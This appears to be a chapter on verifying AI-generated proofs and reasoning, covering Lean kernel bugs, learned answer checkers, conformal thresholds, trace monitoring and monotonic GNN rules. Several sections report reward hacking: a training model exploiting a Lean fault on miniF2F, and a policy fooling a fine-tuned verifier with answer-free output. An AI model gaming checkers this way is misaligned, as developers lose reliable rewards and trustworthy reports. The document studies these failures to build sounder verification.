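A person who receives a machine-checked proof does not have to read it. According to *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), they only have to confirm that the proof passed the checker and that the statement it proves is the intended one. Mistranslated formal statements are common, so experts on Tsoukalas and colleagues' team compared the Lean version with the original conjecture each time an Erdős problem was solved.

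Proofs about software can also require trusting a model of the hardware it runs on. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), researchers had Claude Code write proofs about xv6, a small operating system, down to the bytes of the compiled program. They didn't read the proofs because Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, had verified them. But the theorems depend on a formal model of the processor, and the researchers found a bug in that model during the project.

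The kernel can also have bugs. In the summer of 2026, Lean's developers fixed several *soundness bugs*, which *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines as kernel faults that allow proofs of false statements. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* therefore overstates the guarantee when it says that AlphaProof's verified proofs are as reliable as the axioms of mathematics and that hallucination is completely eliminated.

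Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). An attacker could exploit it only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and it did not affect comparator, the tool recommended for checking suspicious proofs. Six days later, the developers released *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) to fix a bug that could be exploited even when proofs were checked with comparator.

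An independently written kernel, nanoda, did not have that second bug, but it had a different one that had only recently been fixed. *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a bogus proof about the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, that passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. *Lean 4.33.1* (August 2026) fixed two more bugs for which OpenAI's internal models had produced exploits. nanoda rejected the exploits of one bug but accepted a bogus proof based on the other.

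Such proofs need careful construction, so an honest mathematician is very unlikely to write one by accident. A model rewarded whenever a proof passes is more likely to produce one, because its training favours anything that passes. Gittis (2025) reported on a Lean forum that a model in training had reached 99.83% on the miniF2F benchmark, and that every proof used the same fault. Lean's display showed that no goals remained, while the kernel reported an error. The kernel was right, so basing the reward on its verdict would have preserved the proposing arrangement's guarantee. Requiring each proof to pass two independent kernels adds protection.

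### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. OpenAI offers Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promises more as it obtains them, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI concedes that the rest could have issues, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

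The guarantee covers only what has been proved in Lean. If a manuscript's main theorem has a complete Lean proof, a reader has to compare the Lean statement with the one in the manuscript and trust the kernel. Without a Lean proof, someone has to referee a long argument by a language model, with no proven error rate.

A missing Lean proof is not evidence of a mistake, because Lean's library covers some fields much better than others. Tsoukalas and colleagues had most of their successes in fields where the library is mature. The formalised results are therefore not a random sample of the collection, so they provide no statistical bound on errors in the rest. Anyone who calls all 722 manuscripts verified has switched from proposing to rescue and is relying on the model's output alone for part of the collection.

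### Rescuing rejected answers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied rescue in training language models on mathematics. Developers usually reward a model when a rule-based program finds that the model's final answer matches an answer key. These programs ignore the reasoning, but they are a good test of the arrangement because their specification is clear and their rejections are often wrong.

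The researchers collected 8,000 answers to questions from four training sets and had GPT-4o label whether each one matched the answer key. Two people independently labelled 1,000 answers, and their agreement with GPT-4o was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

Three widely used rule-based checkers had a precision of about 99% or more on answers from a strong open model. Huang and colleagues report that the checkers' average recall, the share of right answers they accepted, was only 86%, but that figure matches the average for the simplest checker, which mostly compares strings of characters. The other two can interpret formulas and averaged 92% and 93%, though even they may reject 45° when the answer key has π/4.

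Recall also fell as the models that wrote the answers grew stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult questions that only strong models can solve, because the rules often misjudge the answers to those questions. On a dataset that also covered subjects such as physics and finance, the recall of the Hugging Face checker, one of the two better checkers, dropped to 47%. A developer who relies on such rules therefore withholds rewards from a growing share of correct answers as the models improve.

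Their remedy was a hybrid in which a language model checks only the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. Among those rejected answers, a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accepted 49% of the correct ones, and 68% of the answers it accepted were correct. These rates are almost the same as the rescuer's in the thousand-trace example before its error rate rose. On DeepscaleR, the main training set, the hybrid raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8%, but the share of accepted answers that were wrong also rose, from 0.5% to 1.4%.

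Huang and colleagues then used each checker to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that averaged 41.0 on six mathematics benchmarks. Training with the rule alone raised the average to 55.0. Training with the hybrid raised it to 57.3 but took about a quarter longer. Each score comes from the run's best checkpoint, so luck may explain part of the 2.3-point difference. The hybrid approach also helped on two other datasets, where a checker called general-verifier rechecked the answers the rule had rejected.

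The researchers fine-tuned the small reasoning model on labelled examples, which raised its recall on the rejected answers from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. Despite these gains, the rewards agreed with GPT-4o's judgement for only about 450 training iterations. The rewards then rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores fell, because the model in training had learned to produce output that contained no real answer but was still accepted by the fine-tuned checker.

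The best checkpoint from that run scored 55.6, barely above the rule alone, and accuracy later collapsed. The results elsewhere were worse:

| Training set and test | Rule alone | With general-verifier | With the fine-tuned checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR, six mathematics benchmarks | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1, six mathematics benchmarks | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified, graduate science questions | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

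On the science questions, the model trained with the fine-tuned checker scored slightly below the 36.4 it had scored before any training. The test on labelled answers could not have predicted this, because those answers came from models that had never trained against the checker.

Huang and colleagues tested several checkers for weaknesses by giving them 13 kinds of empty or misleading answer to 471 problems. Fine-tuning had made their own checker easier to fool with one kind, which succeeded 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7%. The original small model and general-verifier were also easy to fool, although neither had shown signs of being exploited in training. For the small model, the researchers suspect that the model it was checking in training was too weak to discover how to fool it. If so, a lack of visible exploitation in training is poor evidence that a checker will be reliable with a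 stronger model.

Two checkers from the xVerify family did much better. They are *discriminative*, meaning that they give a verdict directly instead of writing out their reasoning first, as *generative* checkers do. No kind of attack in the main results succeeded against them much more than 1% of the time. In a training run with the larger one, rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to affect the verdict, and that training on yes-or-no verdicts teaches a checker to ignore irrelevant features.

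They recommend using rules alone where these have both high precision and high recall, using a hybrid where effective rules are lacking, and preferring a discriminative checker for the learned part. This is sensible advice for training, where a few undeserved rewards may do little harm, but it does not restore soundness. xVerify resisted 13 kinds of attack and one model in training, but another model might still exploit it. GPT-4o is also a learned checker, so an exploit that fooled both would not show up as a gap between their scores, although falling benchmark results might still reveal it.

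### Rescue with a certificate

A system can sometimes recover wrongly rejected answers and stay sound. For example, a learned model can propose the conversion 45 × π/180 = π/4 and leave an exact program to check it, so the learned model never decides whether 45° equals π/4. In the thousand-trace example, a model that found valid justifications for half of the 84 wrongly rejected traces would raise the number of correct traces accepted to 558, with no wrong ones accepted. If the model got worse, that number would fall back towards 516, but the system would still accept no wrong traces.

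*Keel* (2026) applies the same idea to Linux. Users can load small programs into the core of the operating system once a built-in verifier has found them safe, but the verifier cannot recognise every safe program. With *proof-carrying code*, a program can arrive with a certificate, which is a proof of the point the verifier could not settle, and a small checker examines it. The certificate may come from any source, including an unreliable one. *Keel* presents such a checker, along with Lean proofs that it is sound and that its time and memory use grow only in proportion to its input. Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write both the checker and the proofs.

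This works only if someone can write down what counts as a valid justification, which is easy for degrees and radians but not for the notebook trace's claim about sales tax.

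## Setting a threshold with a bounded error rate

Turning a learned score into a verdict requires a threshold, which people often pick by habit or by tuning. *Split conformal prediction* instead uses a calibration set to calculate a threshold with a proven limit on its error rate. The method applies to any score, even if nobody knows how the score works, so it suits a learned graph property.

### Ninety-nine wrong traces

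Suppose a GNN scores each trace by how well its steps support one another, and a developer wants to accept at most 10% of wrong traces. The developer scores 99 wrong traces that were not used in training and sets the threshold at the 90th smallest score. The checker accepts a new trace only if it scores above this threshold.

This works because a new wrong trace from the same source as the 99 differs from them only in having arrived last, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It beats the threshold only if it lands in the top ten, which has a probability of 10 in 100.

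For *n* calibration cases and a target error rate of α, the threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. The probability that a new case falls at or below the threshold is the *coverage*, and it satisfies

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

With 99 cases and a 10% target, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The coverage is at least 90%, even with ties, and at most 91% if no two scores are equal. Without ties, it is exactly 90% here because 100 × 0.9 is a whole number. With fewer than nine cases, the rank is higher than the number of scores, so the checker has to reject everything.

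The proof assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the 100 traces was equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. The proof assumes nothing about the score, so the limit would hold even if the scores were random numbers, although the threshold would then also reject about 90% of the correct traces.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new traces. A developer has only one calibration set, so the true coverage of their threshold may be lower. About 6% of calibration sets of size 99 would produce a threshold with true coverage below 85%.

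### Deleting doubtful claims

Rejecting a whole trace because of one bad step also discards the good steps. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto used the same calculation to delete doubtful claims from a model's answer, so that everything left is true with a chosen probability. Their method judges each claim on its own, which works for a biography, but in an argument it can delete a step that later steps depend on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about an investment's annual interest rate, where claim-by-claim filtering deleted the formula for compound interest but kept three sentences that begin "In the formula".

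Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard. An ordered list of claims is *coherently factual* if every claim in it is deducible from the claims before it, the question, and a body of accepted knowledge that they call the ground truth. What counts as accepted depends on the question. A solver may usually assume that √2 is irrational, but not when the task is to prove it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues leave "deducible" undefined, because a step obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild, and rely on human annotators to judge it. The notebook trace's claim about tax fails this standard because neither the problem nor common knowledge supports it, though a true but irrelevant remark would pass.

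With a perfect dependency graph, filtering would be easy. The graph would have one extra node for the question and the ground truth, and a program would keep exactly those claims that arrows connect back to it. Nobody has such graphs, so the method uses an *approximate deducibility graph*, which contains only the claims and has no cycles. It must meet two conditions, both about sets of claims that include all their own ancestors (an ancestor of a claim is any claim from which arrows lead to it):

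- If some ordering of the set is coherently factual, then every ordering that respects the arrows is too.
- If no ordering of the set is coherently factual, then adding more claims doesn't help.

Unnecessary arrows are allowed if they create no cycle, but a missing arrow can violate the second condition. If the graph has no arrow from the interest formula to a sentence about its symbols, that sentence counts as a complete set by itself, even though it is incoherent until the formula is added.

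The filter then works as follows:

1. GPT-4 splits the answer into claims, and GPT-4o draws the graph.
2. GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question. The fewer of them support a claim, the higher that claim's risk score.
3. For each risk level in the trace, a program keeps the claims at or below that level and then deletes any claim that has lost an ancestor. This gives a series of candidate sets, from nothing up to the whole trace.
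4. For each calibration trace, annotators' labels determine the lowest risk level whose candidate set is not coherently factual. This is the trace's *tolerable risk*, and it is infinite if every candidate set is sound.
5. The program sorts these values to find a cutoff. With 50 calibration traces and a 10% target, the cutoff is the fifth smallest.
6. For a new trace, the program outputs the largest candidate set whose risk level is below the cutoff.

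Take the notebook trace with steps 2 and 4 repaired and the tax claim left in. The arrows run from 1 to 2, from 2 and 3 to 4, from 4 to 5 and from 5 to 6. With some invented risk scores, the candidate sets look like this:

| Risk level | Steps at or below it | Steps left after the deletions | Coherently factual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0.2 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2 | yes |
| 0.3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2 | yes |
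| 0.8 | all six | all six | no |

The tolerable risk is 0.8. If the cutoff from calibration were 0.5, the filter would output steps 1 and 2 and drop the answer. The bill does not depend on the tax claim, but the graph has an arrow from step 3 to step 4, so deleting step 3 also deletes steps 4, 5 and 6. Without that arrow, the output would be a complete and correct solution.

### Which bound needs a good graph

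Rubin-Toles and colleagues prove that the output is coherently factual with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration traces and the new trace are exchangeable. Every candidate set below a trace's tolerable risk is sound by definition. The output can therefore be faulty only if the new trace's tolerable risk is lower than the cutoff, which has probability at most α by the argument about ranks. The proof requires no assumptions about the quality of the graph.

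They also prove an upper bound of 1 − α + 1/(n+1) on the probability that the output is sound, which is about 92% for 50 traces and a 10% target. This upper bound requires every graph to meet both conditions and every trace to contain an error. If a candidate set below the cutoff is faulty, the output contains that set, so the second condition makes the output faulty too. With a bad graph, a larger set might restore a missing premise. The output could then be sound more often than the user asked for, but more claims would be deleted.

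A bad graph cannot break the lower bound when annotators judge each candidate set by reading its text, even though a sound rule applied to that graph lets faults through. If a missing arrow has made a set incoherent, the annotators count it as a failure, and the calibration lowers the cutoff to compensate. Rubin-Toles and colleagues call these judgments gold labels. Their silver labels, which take less work to produce, record only whether each claim would be true if its ancestors in the graph were true. Silver labels do not detect a missing arrow, so the bound covers what the graph implies about the text, which may differ from what a reader would conclude.

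Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, blur this distinction. Their system checks each scientific claim as a language model writes it and, after a failure, has the model try again from the last verified claim. They state that the lower bound holds however the system builds its graph, because a fixed procedure applied to exchangeable cases gives exchangeable results. In an appendix, they give the coverage as (1 − α)(1 − ε) when the system misses a share ε of the true dependencies. With α = 10% and ε = 8%, that would be 82.8%.

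The two statements are compatible only if the first concerns labels from the text and the second concerns labels that rely on the graph. Even then, the formula looks too optimistic, since a program that misses 8% of arrows would find every arrow in only about 61% of graphs the size of the notebook trace's. Mo and colleagues offer no proof of the formula, and their paper adds little independent evidence. It repeats long passages of Rubin-Toles and colleagues almost word for word, including the proof in that earlier paper, and it gives GPT-4's accuracy on the same physics benchmark as 43.5% in one place and 45.8% in another.

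### Results on MATH and FELM

Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested the filter on competition problems from MATH, with GPT-4 as the solver. They calibrated on silver labels, and the results stayed within the theoretical bounds when checked against gold labels. In the abstract, they report keeping 80% or more of the claims at 90% factuality. In the body, they give "close to 80%" at that level and nearly 90% at 85% factuality. In a related test, 28% of GPT's unfiltered answers contained an error, so raising the share of sound outputs from about 72% to 90% meant removing roughly a fifth of the claims.

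Filtering often deleted the final answer the user wanted. At the 10% target, only 64% of the error-free outputs still contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the claim-by-claim filter.

Two simpler methods did worse on MATH. One applied the claim-by-claim filter, then deleted every claim that had lost an ancestor. Its outputs were coherent, but it overshot the target level and so kept fewer claims at any given target. The other replaced the graph with a chain in which each claim depends on the one before it. It kept fewer claims at most targets, which is some evidence that the graph's branching carries useful information.

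The chain did better on FELM, a set of word problems, perhaps because the arguments there are more linear. FELM has only silver labels, and the filter's results deviated slightly from the target. Either the graphs or the labels could be responsible, and there is no way to tell which without gold labels.

The researchers also gave the filtered outputs back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. Error rates fell from 28% to between 10 and 14%, depending on the target, compared with between 17 and 26% when the outputs came from the claim-by-claim filter. These are measured rates, and the theorem doesn't cover the completed answers.

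The first ten of GPT-4o's graphs all met the two conditions, but this would not be surprising even if a quarter of its graphs were invalid. Only four of the first ten graphs by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct met both conditions. GPT-4o had difficulty with answers with many claims, which is a serious limitation because a reasoning model may write several hundred steps.

### Watching a trace as it grows

When a system takes many steps before it answers, a developer would like to stop a failing attempt early. Checking after every step makes a false alarm more likely, because even a small chance of one at each step adds up over a long attempt.

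*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in an attempt, however long it runs. A false alarm means flagging an attempt that would have ended in a correct answer. The notebook trace counts as a success by that standard, so the limit applies to final answers and does not establish whether the steps are valid.

After each step *t*, some checker gives a score S_t. From the scores so far, E-valuator computes the ratio

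M_t = p₀(S₁, …, S_t) / p₁(S₁, …, S_t),

where p₀ is the probability (or probability density) of those scores among attempts that fail, and p₁ is the same among attempts that succeed. A large ratio is evidence of failure. Imagine a checker that scores each step "low" or "high", independently of the other steps. Low scores make up 60% of the scores in failing attempts and 30% in successful ones. Each low score then multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.3 = 2, and each high score multiplies it by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. After four low scores in a row, the ratio is 16.

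In a successful attempt, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler starts with 1 dollar, and each step multiplies the money by 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (0.4/0.7) = 1 on average, so the average change is zero. If the gambler stops on reaching 10 dollars, the average amount is still at most 1 dollar, so the chance of ever reaching 10 is at most 1 in 10. In general, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 1/α in a successful attempt is at most α. This is *Ville's inequality*, and it covers all the steps together. With a 10% limit, an alarm at a ratio of 10 would need no calibration cases.

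The inequality requires the exact ratio, which can't be computed because the two distributions are unknown. Sadhuka and colleagues instead estimate the ratio by training a simple classifier for each step on half of the calibration set, then use the other half to set the threshold. For each successful attempt in that second half, they record the highest value the estimated ratio reached. An attempt sets off an alarm at some step exactly when its highest value exceeds the threshold, so they need only one number per attempt. They use one of these numbers as the threshold.

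They choose a higher rank for the threshold than split conformal prediction does, so that the false alarm rate stays below α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. The rank *k* is the smallest number for which a binomial count with *n* trials and success probability 1 − α reaches *k* with probability at most δ. To keep the overall false alarm rate below 10%, they would set α to 9% and δ to 1%. With *n* = 99 successful attempts, the threshold is then the 97th smallest maximum, whereas split conformal prediction with a 10% target would use the 90th. The higher rank protects against an unlucky calibration set. With fewer than 49 successful attempts, the threshold is infinite and the alarm never goes off.

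A calibrated score, where for example 30% of attempts scored 0.3 succeed, does not by itself limit false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example that can be worked through with 100,000 attempts. A checker gives 99,000 of them a score of 0.005, and 495 of those succeed. It gives the other 1,000 a score of 0.5, and 500 succeed. Both scores are calibrated. But a developer who rejects every attempt scored below 0.01, hoping for a 1% false alarm rate, rejects 495 of the 995 successful attempts, or about half.

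The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4 and two tool-using agents across six datasets. The table shows the results with a false alarm limit of 40% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts.

| Method | Successful attempts flagged | Failing attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag when the raw score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
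| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

Only the last two methods stayed within the limit. E-valuator caught more than twice as many failing attempts as the method in the last row, but that method raised less than a third of the false alarms it was allowed, so the two are hard to compare directly. E-valuator stayed within the limit on all six datasets and at every level tested. The checkers were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70. A 40% limit is also looser than most users would accept.

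On MATH, with a limit of 30%, E-valuator flagged failing attempts after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. Stopping flagged attempts could save 16% of the tokens but reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if the developer uses the saved tokens for new attempts. Many of the alarms came after the first step, when a checker has little reasoning to assess, so it may be detecting the difficulty of the question more than flaws in the reasoning.

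### Hard questions inside an average

A 90% guarantee applies to the average over all questions, so the rate can differ greatly between kinds of question. If a filter's output is sound for 97% of easy questions and 62% of hard ones, and 80% of the questions are easy, the overall rate is 90%. The theorem still holds, but someone who asks only hard questions gets a faulty output 38% of the time.

Calibrating each group separately fixes this, but only for the groups someone has defined. It also requires more labelling. Five subjects with 99 cases each need 495 labels, and a rare subject may never have enough. The program must also assign each question to a group by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the verdict. Mo and colleagues do this for physics, chemistry and mathematics using vocabulary and notation, and use a common threshold when the subject is unclear. They report that calibrating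 by subject raised the share of valid physics claims from 89.1% to 91.7%, but this figure warrants the same caution as their other results.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues describe two other approaches. Terrance Liu and Zhiwei Steven Wu extended Mohri and Hashimoto's filter so that its guarantee holds within each of several groups. Even with finer groups, the guarantee can't be made to hold for each individual question, because the calibration set may contain nothing like it. John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès let the level of the guarantee vary, so that when a fixed level would delete too much of an answer, the filter can keep more claims under a weaker guarantee.

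### New cases unlike the old ones

Exchangeability is easy to lose. Suppose the developer with the 99 wrong traces switches to a new language model whose mistakes are more convincing, and 30% of its wrong traces score above the old threshold. The false acceptance rate is then 30%, but the calculation doesn't reveal the change because the scores of wrong traces look like the scores of good ones.

Choosing among several attempts also breaks the assumption, even if the model and the questions stay the same. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a question, all wrong, and the developer submits the one with the highest score. If the scores are independent and each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, the submitted one passes with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The threshold was calibrated on single attempts, so it doesn't account for this selection. The developer can correct for it by calibrating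 on the highest score from each group of ten wrong attempts, but this raises the threshold, so more correct traces fail. E-valuator handles repeated checks in the same way, by recording the maximum over all steps.

When the model or subject changes, the most reliable remedy is to label a new calibration set, but this takes time, and the checker has no valid bound until it is done. If the developer can estimate how the mix of cases has changed, they can instead give more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones. The estimate must be good, and the other old cases then contribute little. If only ten of the 99 old traces resemble the new ones, the threshold is about as uncertain as one based on ten traces. Reweighting cannot help with a kind of mistake that is missing from the old set, which is a particular danger when someone trains a model against the checker.

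Statistical monitoring can at least warn that new cases no longer match the old ones. Sadhuka and colleagues cite work by Vladimir Vovk and others that uses the same betting idea to accumulate evidence of such a change. The warning comes only after the checker has judged a number of unusual cases with an invalid threshold.

### Wrong labels and weak scores

The bound is calculated from the labels in the calibration set, so labeling mistakes can make it wrong. Annotators are likely to miss the most convincing errors, which a learned score may also fail to detect. If annotators miss the most convincing 5% of wrong traces, those traces are left out of the calibration set. A threshold that rejects 90% of the remaining 95% rejects only 85.5% of all wrong traces if all the convincing ones pass. The false acceptance rate is then 14.5% instead of the calculated 10%.

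Having a second annotator and discussing disagreements will catch some of these errors, but will roughly double the annotation cost. The developer can also allow for the remaining errors by choosing a stricter target. If annotators miss at most 5% of wrong traces, a target of about 5.3% keeps the true error rate at or below 10%, since 0.95 × 0.947 is about 0.90. But the 5% is an estimate, and the stricter target makes the checker reject more good traces. Even with both remedies, what counts as deducible remains unsettled, so the guarantee is only about arguments that satisfy the annotators.

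A weak score does not affect the bound, but it makes the checker less useful. The table shows the share of correct traces that pass when the threshold lets through 10% of wrong ones, assuming the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC of the score | Correct traces accepted |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 10% |
| 0.70 | 29% |
| 0.925 | 77% |
| 0.99 | 98% |

A score with an AUROC of 0.70 is as good as the best checker in the E-valuator experiments, but a threshold on it would discard about seven in ten correct traces. The developer needs a better score to keep more of them. More calibration data would hardly help, because it only makes the threshold more precise.

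Filters for coherent factuality have the same weakness. With hand-made risk scores, they delete nearly 60% of the true claims at high reliability levels, according to Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*. Learning a better score by the usual methods is difficult because the filter either keeps a claim or deletes it, so a slight change to a score usually has no effect on the output and doesn't show how to improve the score. Hittesdorf and colleagues replace the filter with a smooth approximation, which responds to slight changes, and prove that the original guarantee can be recovered. On two reasoning datasets, the learned scores kept up to 141% more claims than the hand-made ones at the same reliability. Learning a score requires separate labelled traces, however. A developer who reused the calibration traces for training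 would lose the guarantee, because the score would fit those traces better than a new one.

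## Restricting the model so that its rules can be read out

A calibrated threshold limits how often a learned score leads to a wrong verdict, but it doesn't show what raises the score. Researchers can make some GNNs more readable by restricting them before training, usually so that adding facts to the input never lowers any output. A network with this property behaves like a set of if-then rules, and a program can test whether a proposed rule belongs to the set.

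### Facts, rules and monotonicity

The rules are written in *Datalog*, a simple logical language for deriving new facts from a database. A *fact* gives a property to one thing or a relation to two, and a *dataset* is a finite set of facts. Here are three facts about the notebook trace:

- Checked(1)
- Supports(1, 2)
- Supports(2, 4)

A Datalog rule has conditions and a conclusion, for example:

Checked(x) ∧ Supports(x, y) → Backed(y)

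This means a step is backed if a checked step supports it. To apply the rule, a program finds every choice of x and y that turns all the conditions into known facts. Only x = 1 and y = 2 works here, so the rule adds Backed(2). If we add Checked(2), the rule also gives Backed(4), and Backed(2) stays. The rule is *monotonic*, meaning new facts never remove a conclusion. The rule "backed unless disputed" is not monotonic, since adding Disputed(2) would remove Backed(2). This form of Datalog has no "not", so it can't express such exceptions.

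A GNN is monotonic if none of its weights are negative, each node combines its neighbours' values by adding them or taking the largest, and the network's other functions meet a few conditions. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) proves that every such network is equivalent to a Datalog program. Applying the program's rules once to any dataset gives exactly the network's predictions. Rules with a fixed number of conditions can capture a sum over any number of neighbours because positive contributions reach a threshold after finitely many neighbours. For example, if each checked supporter adds 0.2 to a step's score and the threshold is 0.5, a rule that requires three different checked supporters also covers every step with more than three.

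### Testing a rule on every input at once

A small network might score a step by multiplying the number of checked steps with arrows into it by 0.6, and predict that the step is backed if the score is at least 0.5. To test the rule above, we build the smallest dataset that meets its conditions, Checked(a) and Supports(a, b). Step b scores 0.6, so the network predicts Backed(b). We also need to test the case where x and y are the same step, Checked(a) and Supports(a, a), where step a also scores 0.6.

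These two runs are enough to check the rule for every possible graph, because any graph where the rule applies contains one of the two small datasets under different names, and additional facts cannot lower the score. The simpler candidate Supports(x, y) → Backed(y) fails because step b scores 0 when the dataset contains only Supports(a, b).

The papers call a rule that passes this test "sound" for the network. *Model-faithful* is a clearer name, because the test proves only that the network makes the rule's prediction whenever the rule's conditions hold, not that the prediction is true.

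The test assumes that no weight is negative. Suppose each disputed step with an arrow into b also subtracts 0.01 from b's score. The network still passes the test on the two small datasets, but with eleven such steps, b scores only 0.49, so the network no longer follows the rule on every graph.

### Ordinary networks and clamped weights

Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, looked for such counterexamples in relational graph convolutional networks (R-GCNs), a popular type of GNN with separate weights for each kind of link. The networks had to predict missing facts in *knowledge graphs*, which store facts about people, places or words as nodes and links. For some datasets, the researchers chose rules such as R(x, y) → S(x, y) and added the rules' consequences to the data, so they knew which rules a network should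 learn.

Morris and colleagues found no model-faithful rules in any of the ordinary R-GCNs. For every output, they found an arrangement of neighbours that lowers it, and enough copies of it push any prediction below the threshold. This was true even of networks that were 99.66% accurate on data consisting mostly of the consequences of simple rules, so the researchers doubt that accuracy is a useful measure for these models. Their definition is very strict, though, because a single graph can break a rule, even if that graph has a huge number of improbable links. The networks may still follow the planted rules on every realistic input.

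The researchers then trained networks while resetting every negative weight to zero after each update, which they call *clamping*. The "WN" datasets come from WordNet, a database of English words. The "FB" datasets come from Freebase, a general collection of facts, and NELL comes from facts a program gathered from the web.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, clamped | One-condition rules, clamped | Planted rules followed, clamped |
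|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN-hier (planted rules) | 98.9% | 98.8% | 31 | 100% |
| FB-hier (planted rules) | 92.2% | 97.5% | 523 | 54% |
| WN18RRv1 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 7 | none planted |
| FB237v1 | 68.4% | 75.0% | 13,640 | none planted |
| NELLv1 | 60.4% | 91.9% | 26 | none planted |
| WN-hier_nmhier (some planted rules have exceptions) | 89.0% | 66.9% | 31 | 52% |
| WN-cup_nmhier (some planted rules have exceptions) | 83.3% | 62.7% | 50 | 50% |

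The last column counts only planted rules without exceptions. Clamping hurt performance much only on the last two datasets, where some planted rules have the form "R and not S, so T". A monotonic network can't represent the "not", and on the last dataset it seems to have learned these rules without their exceptions. It found 85% of the true facts, but only 59% of its predictions were right. The large gain on NELLv1 may partly reflect bad thresholds for the ordinary networks, because the researchers had few usable validation cases for setting thresholds on the standard benchmarks.

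Partial clamping sets only the smallest weights to zero until a chosen share of outputs becomes monotonic. On WN-hier_nmhier, making about 9% of the outputs monotonic reduced accuracy from 89.0% to 79.5%, and the networks still followed none of the planted rules. With about 55% monotonic, accuracy was 69.6% and the networks followed 30% of the planted rules.

The number of rules can also be misleading. On WN-hier, the clamped networks had 31 rules with one condition and 3,095 with two. The ratio is also close to 100 on the other WordNet datasets with planted rules. A network that follows R(x, y) → S(x, y) also follows every rule that adds a second condition to it, so nearly all of the two-condition rules are probably one-condition rules with an irrelevant condition added.

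### Adding a scoring function

These networks can predict a link only between two things that already appear together in some input fact. Most link-prediction systems avoid this limit with a *scoring function*, which takes the network's final numbers for any two nodes and scores each possible relation between them. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, prove that a monotonic max-sum network stays monotonic when combined with a scoring function whose score never falls when one of those numbers rises.

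Some common scoring functions can't meet this condition. TransE, for example, measures the distance between two lists of numbers, so raising a number in one list can move the lists further apart. RESCAL multiplies pairs of numbers from the two lists by weights and adds up the results, so it qualifies if all the weights are zero or positive. NAM, a small neural network, qualifies under similar restrictions. The table gives results for networks that take the largest value among neighbours.

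| Dataset | RESCAL accuracy, ordinary → monotonic | RESCAL rules | NAM accuracy, ordinary → monotonic | NAM rules | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN-hier | 92.7% → 88.6% | 104 | 92.1% → 67.9% | 141 | 605 |
| WN-sym | 96.1% → 94.3% | 42 | 95.7% → 72.2% | 88 | 605 |
| WN-cup_nmhier | 78.0% → 73.2% | 31 | 76.7% → 59.7% | 354 | 605 |
| FB237v1 | 58.8% → 91.0% | 4,797 | 60.5% → 64.0% | 155,348 | 162,000 |
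| WN18RRv1 | 91.5% → 95.8% | 52 | 78.6% → 74.7% | 202 | 405 |
| NELLv1 | 58.9% → 70.6% | 144 | 65.5% → 53.2% | 970 | 980 |

Each rule counted here has only one condition. With RESCAL, the restriction lowered scores by two to five points on the three datasets with planted rules, and the monotonic networks followed between 40% and 92% of those rules. The gains on the other datasets are partly due to weak baselines. On FB237v1, for example, the ordinary RESCAL network accepted 96.5% of the true test facts but also most of the false ones.

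NAM shows that a long list of rules can mean a model predicts too much. On NELLv1, its monotonic version followed 970 of the 980 possible rules because it predicted almost everything. It found every true fact, but barely half of its predictions were right.

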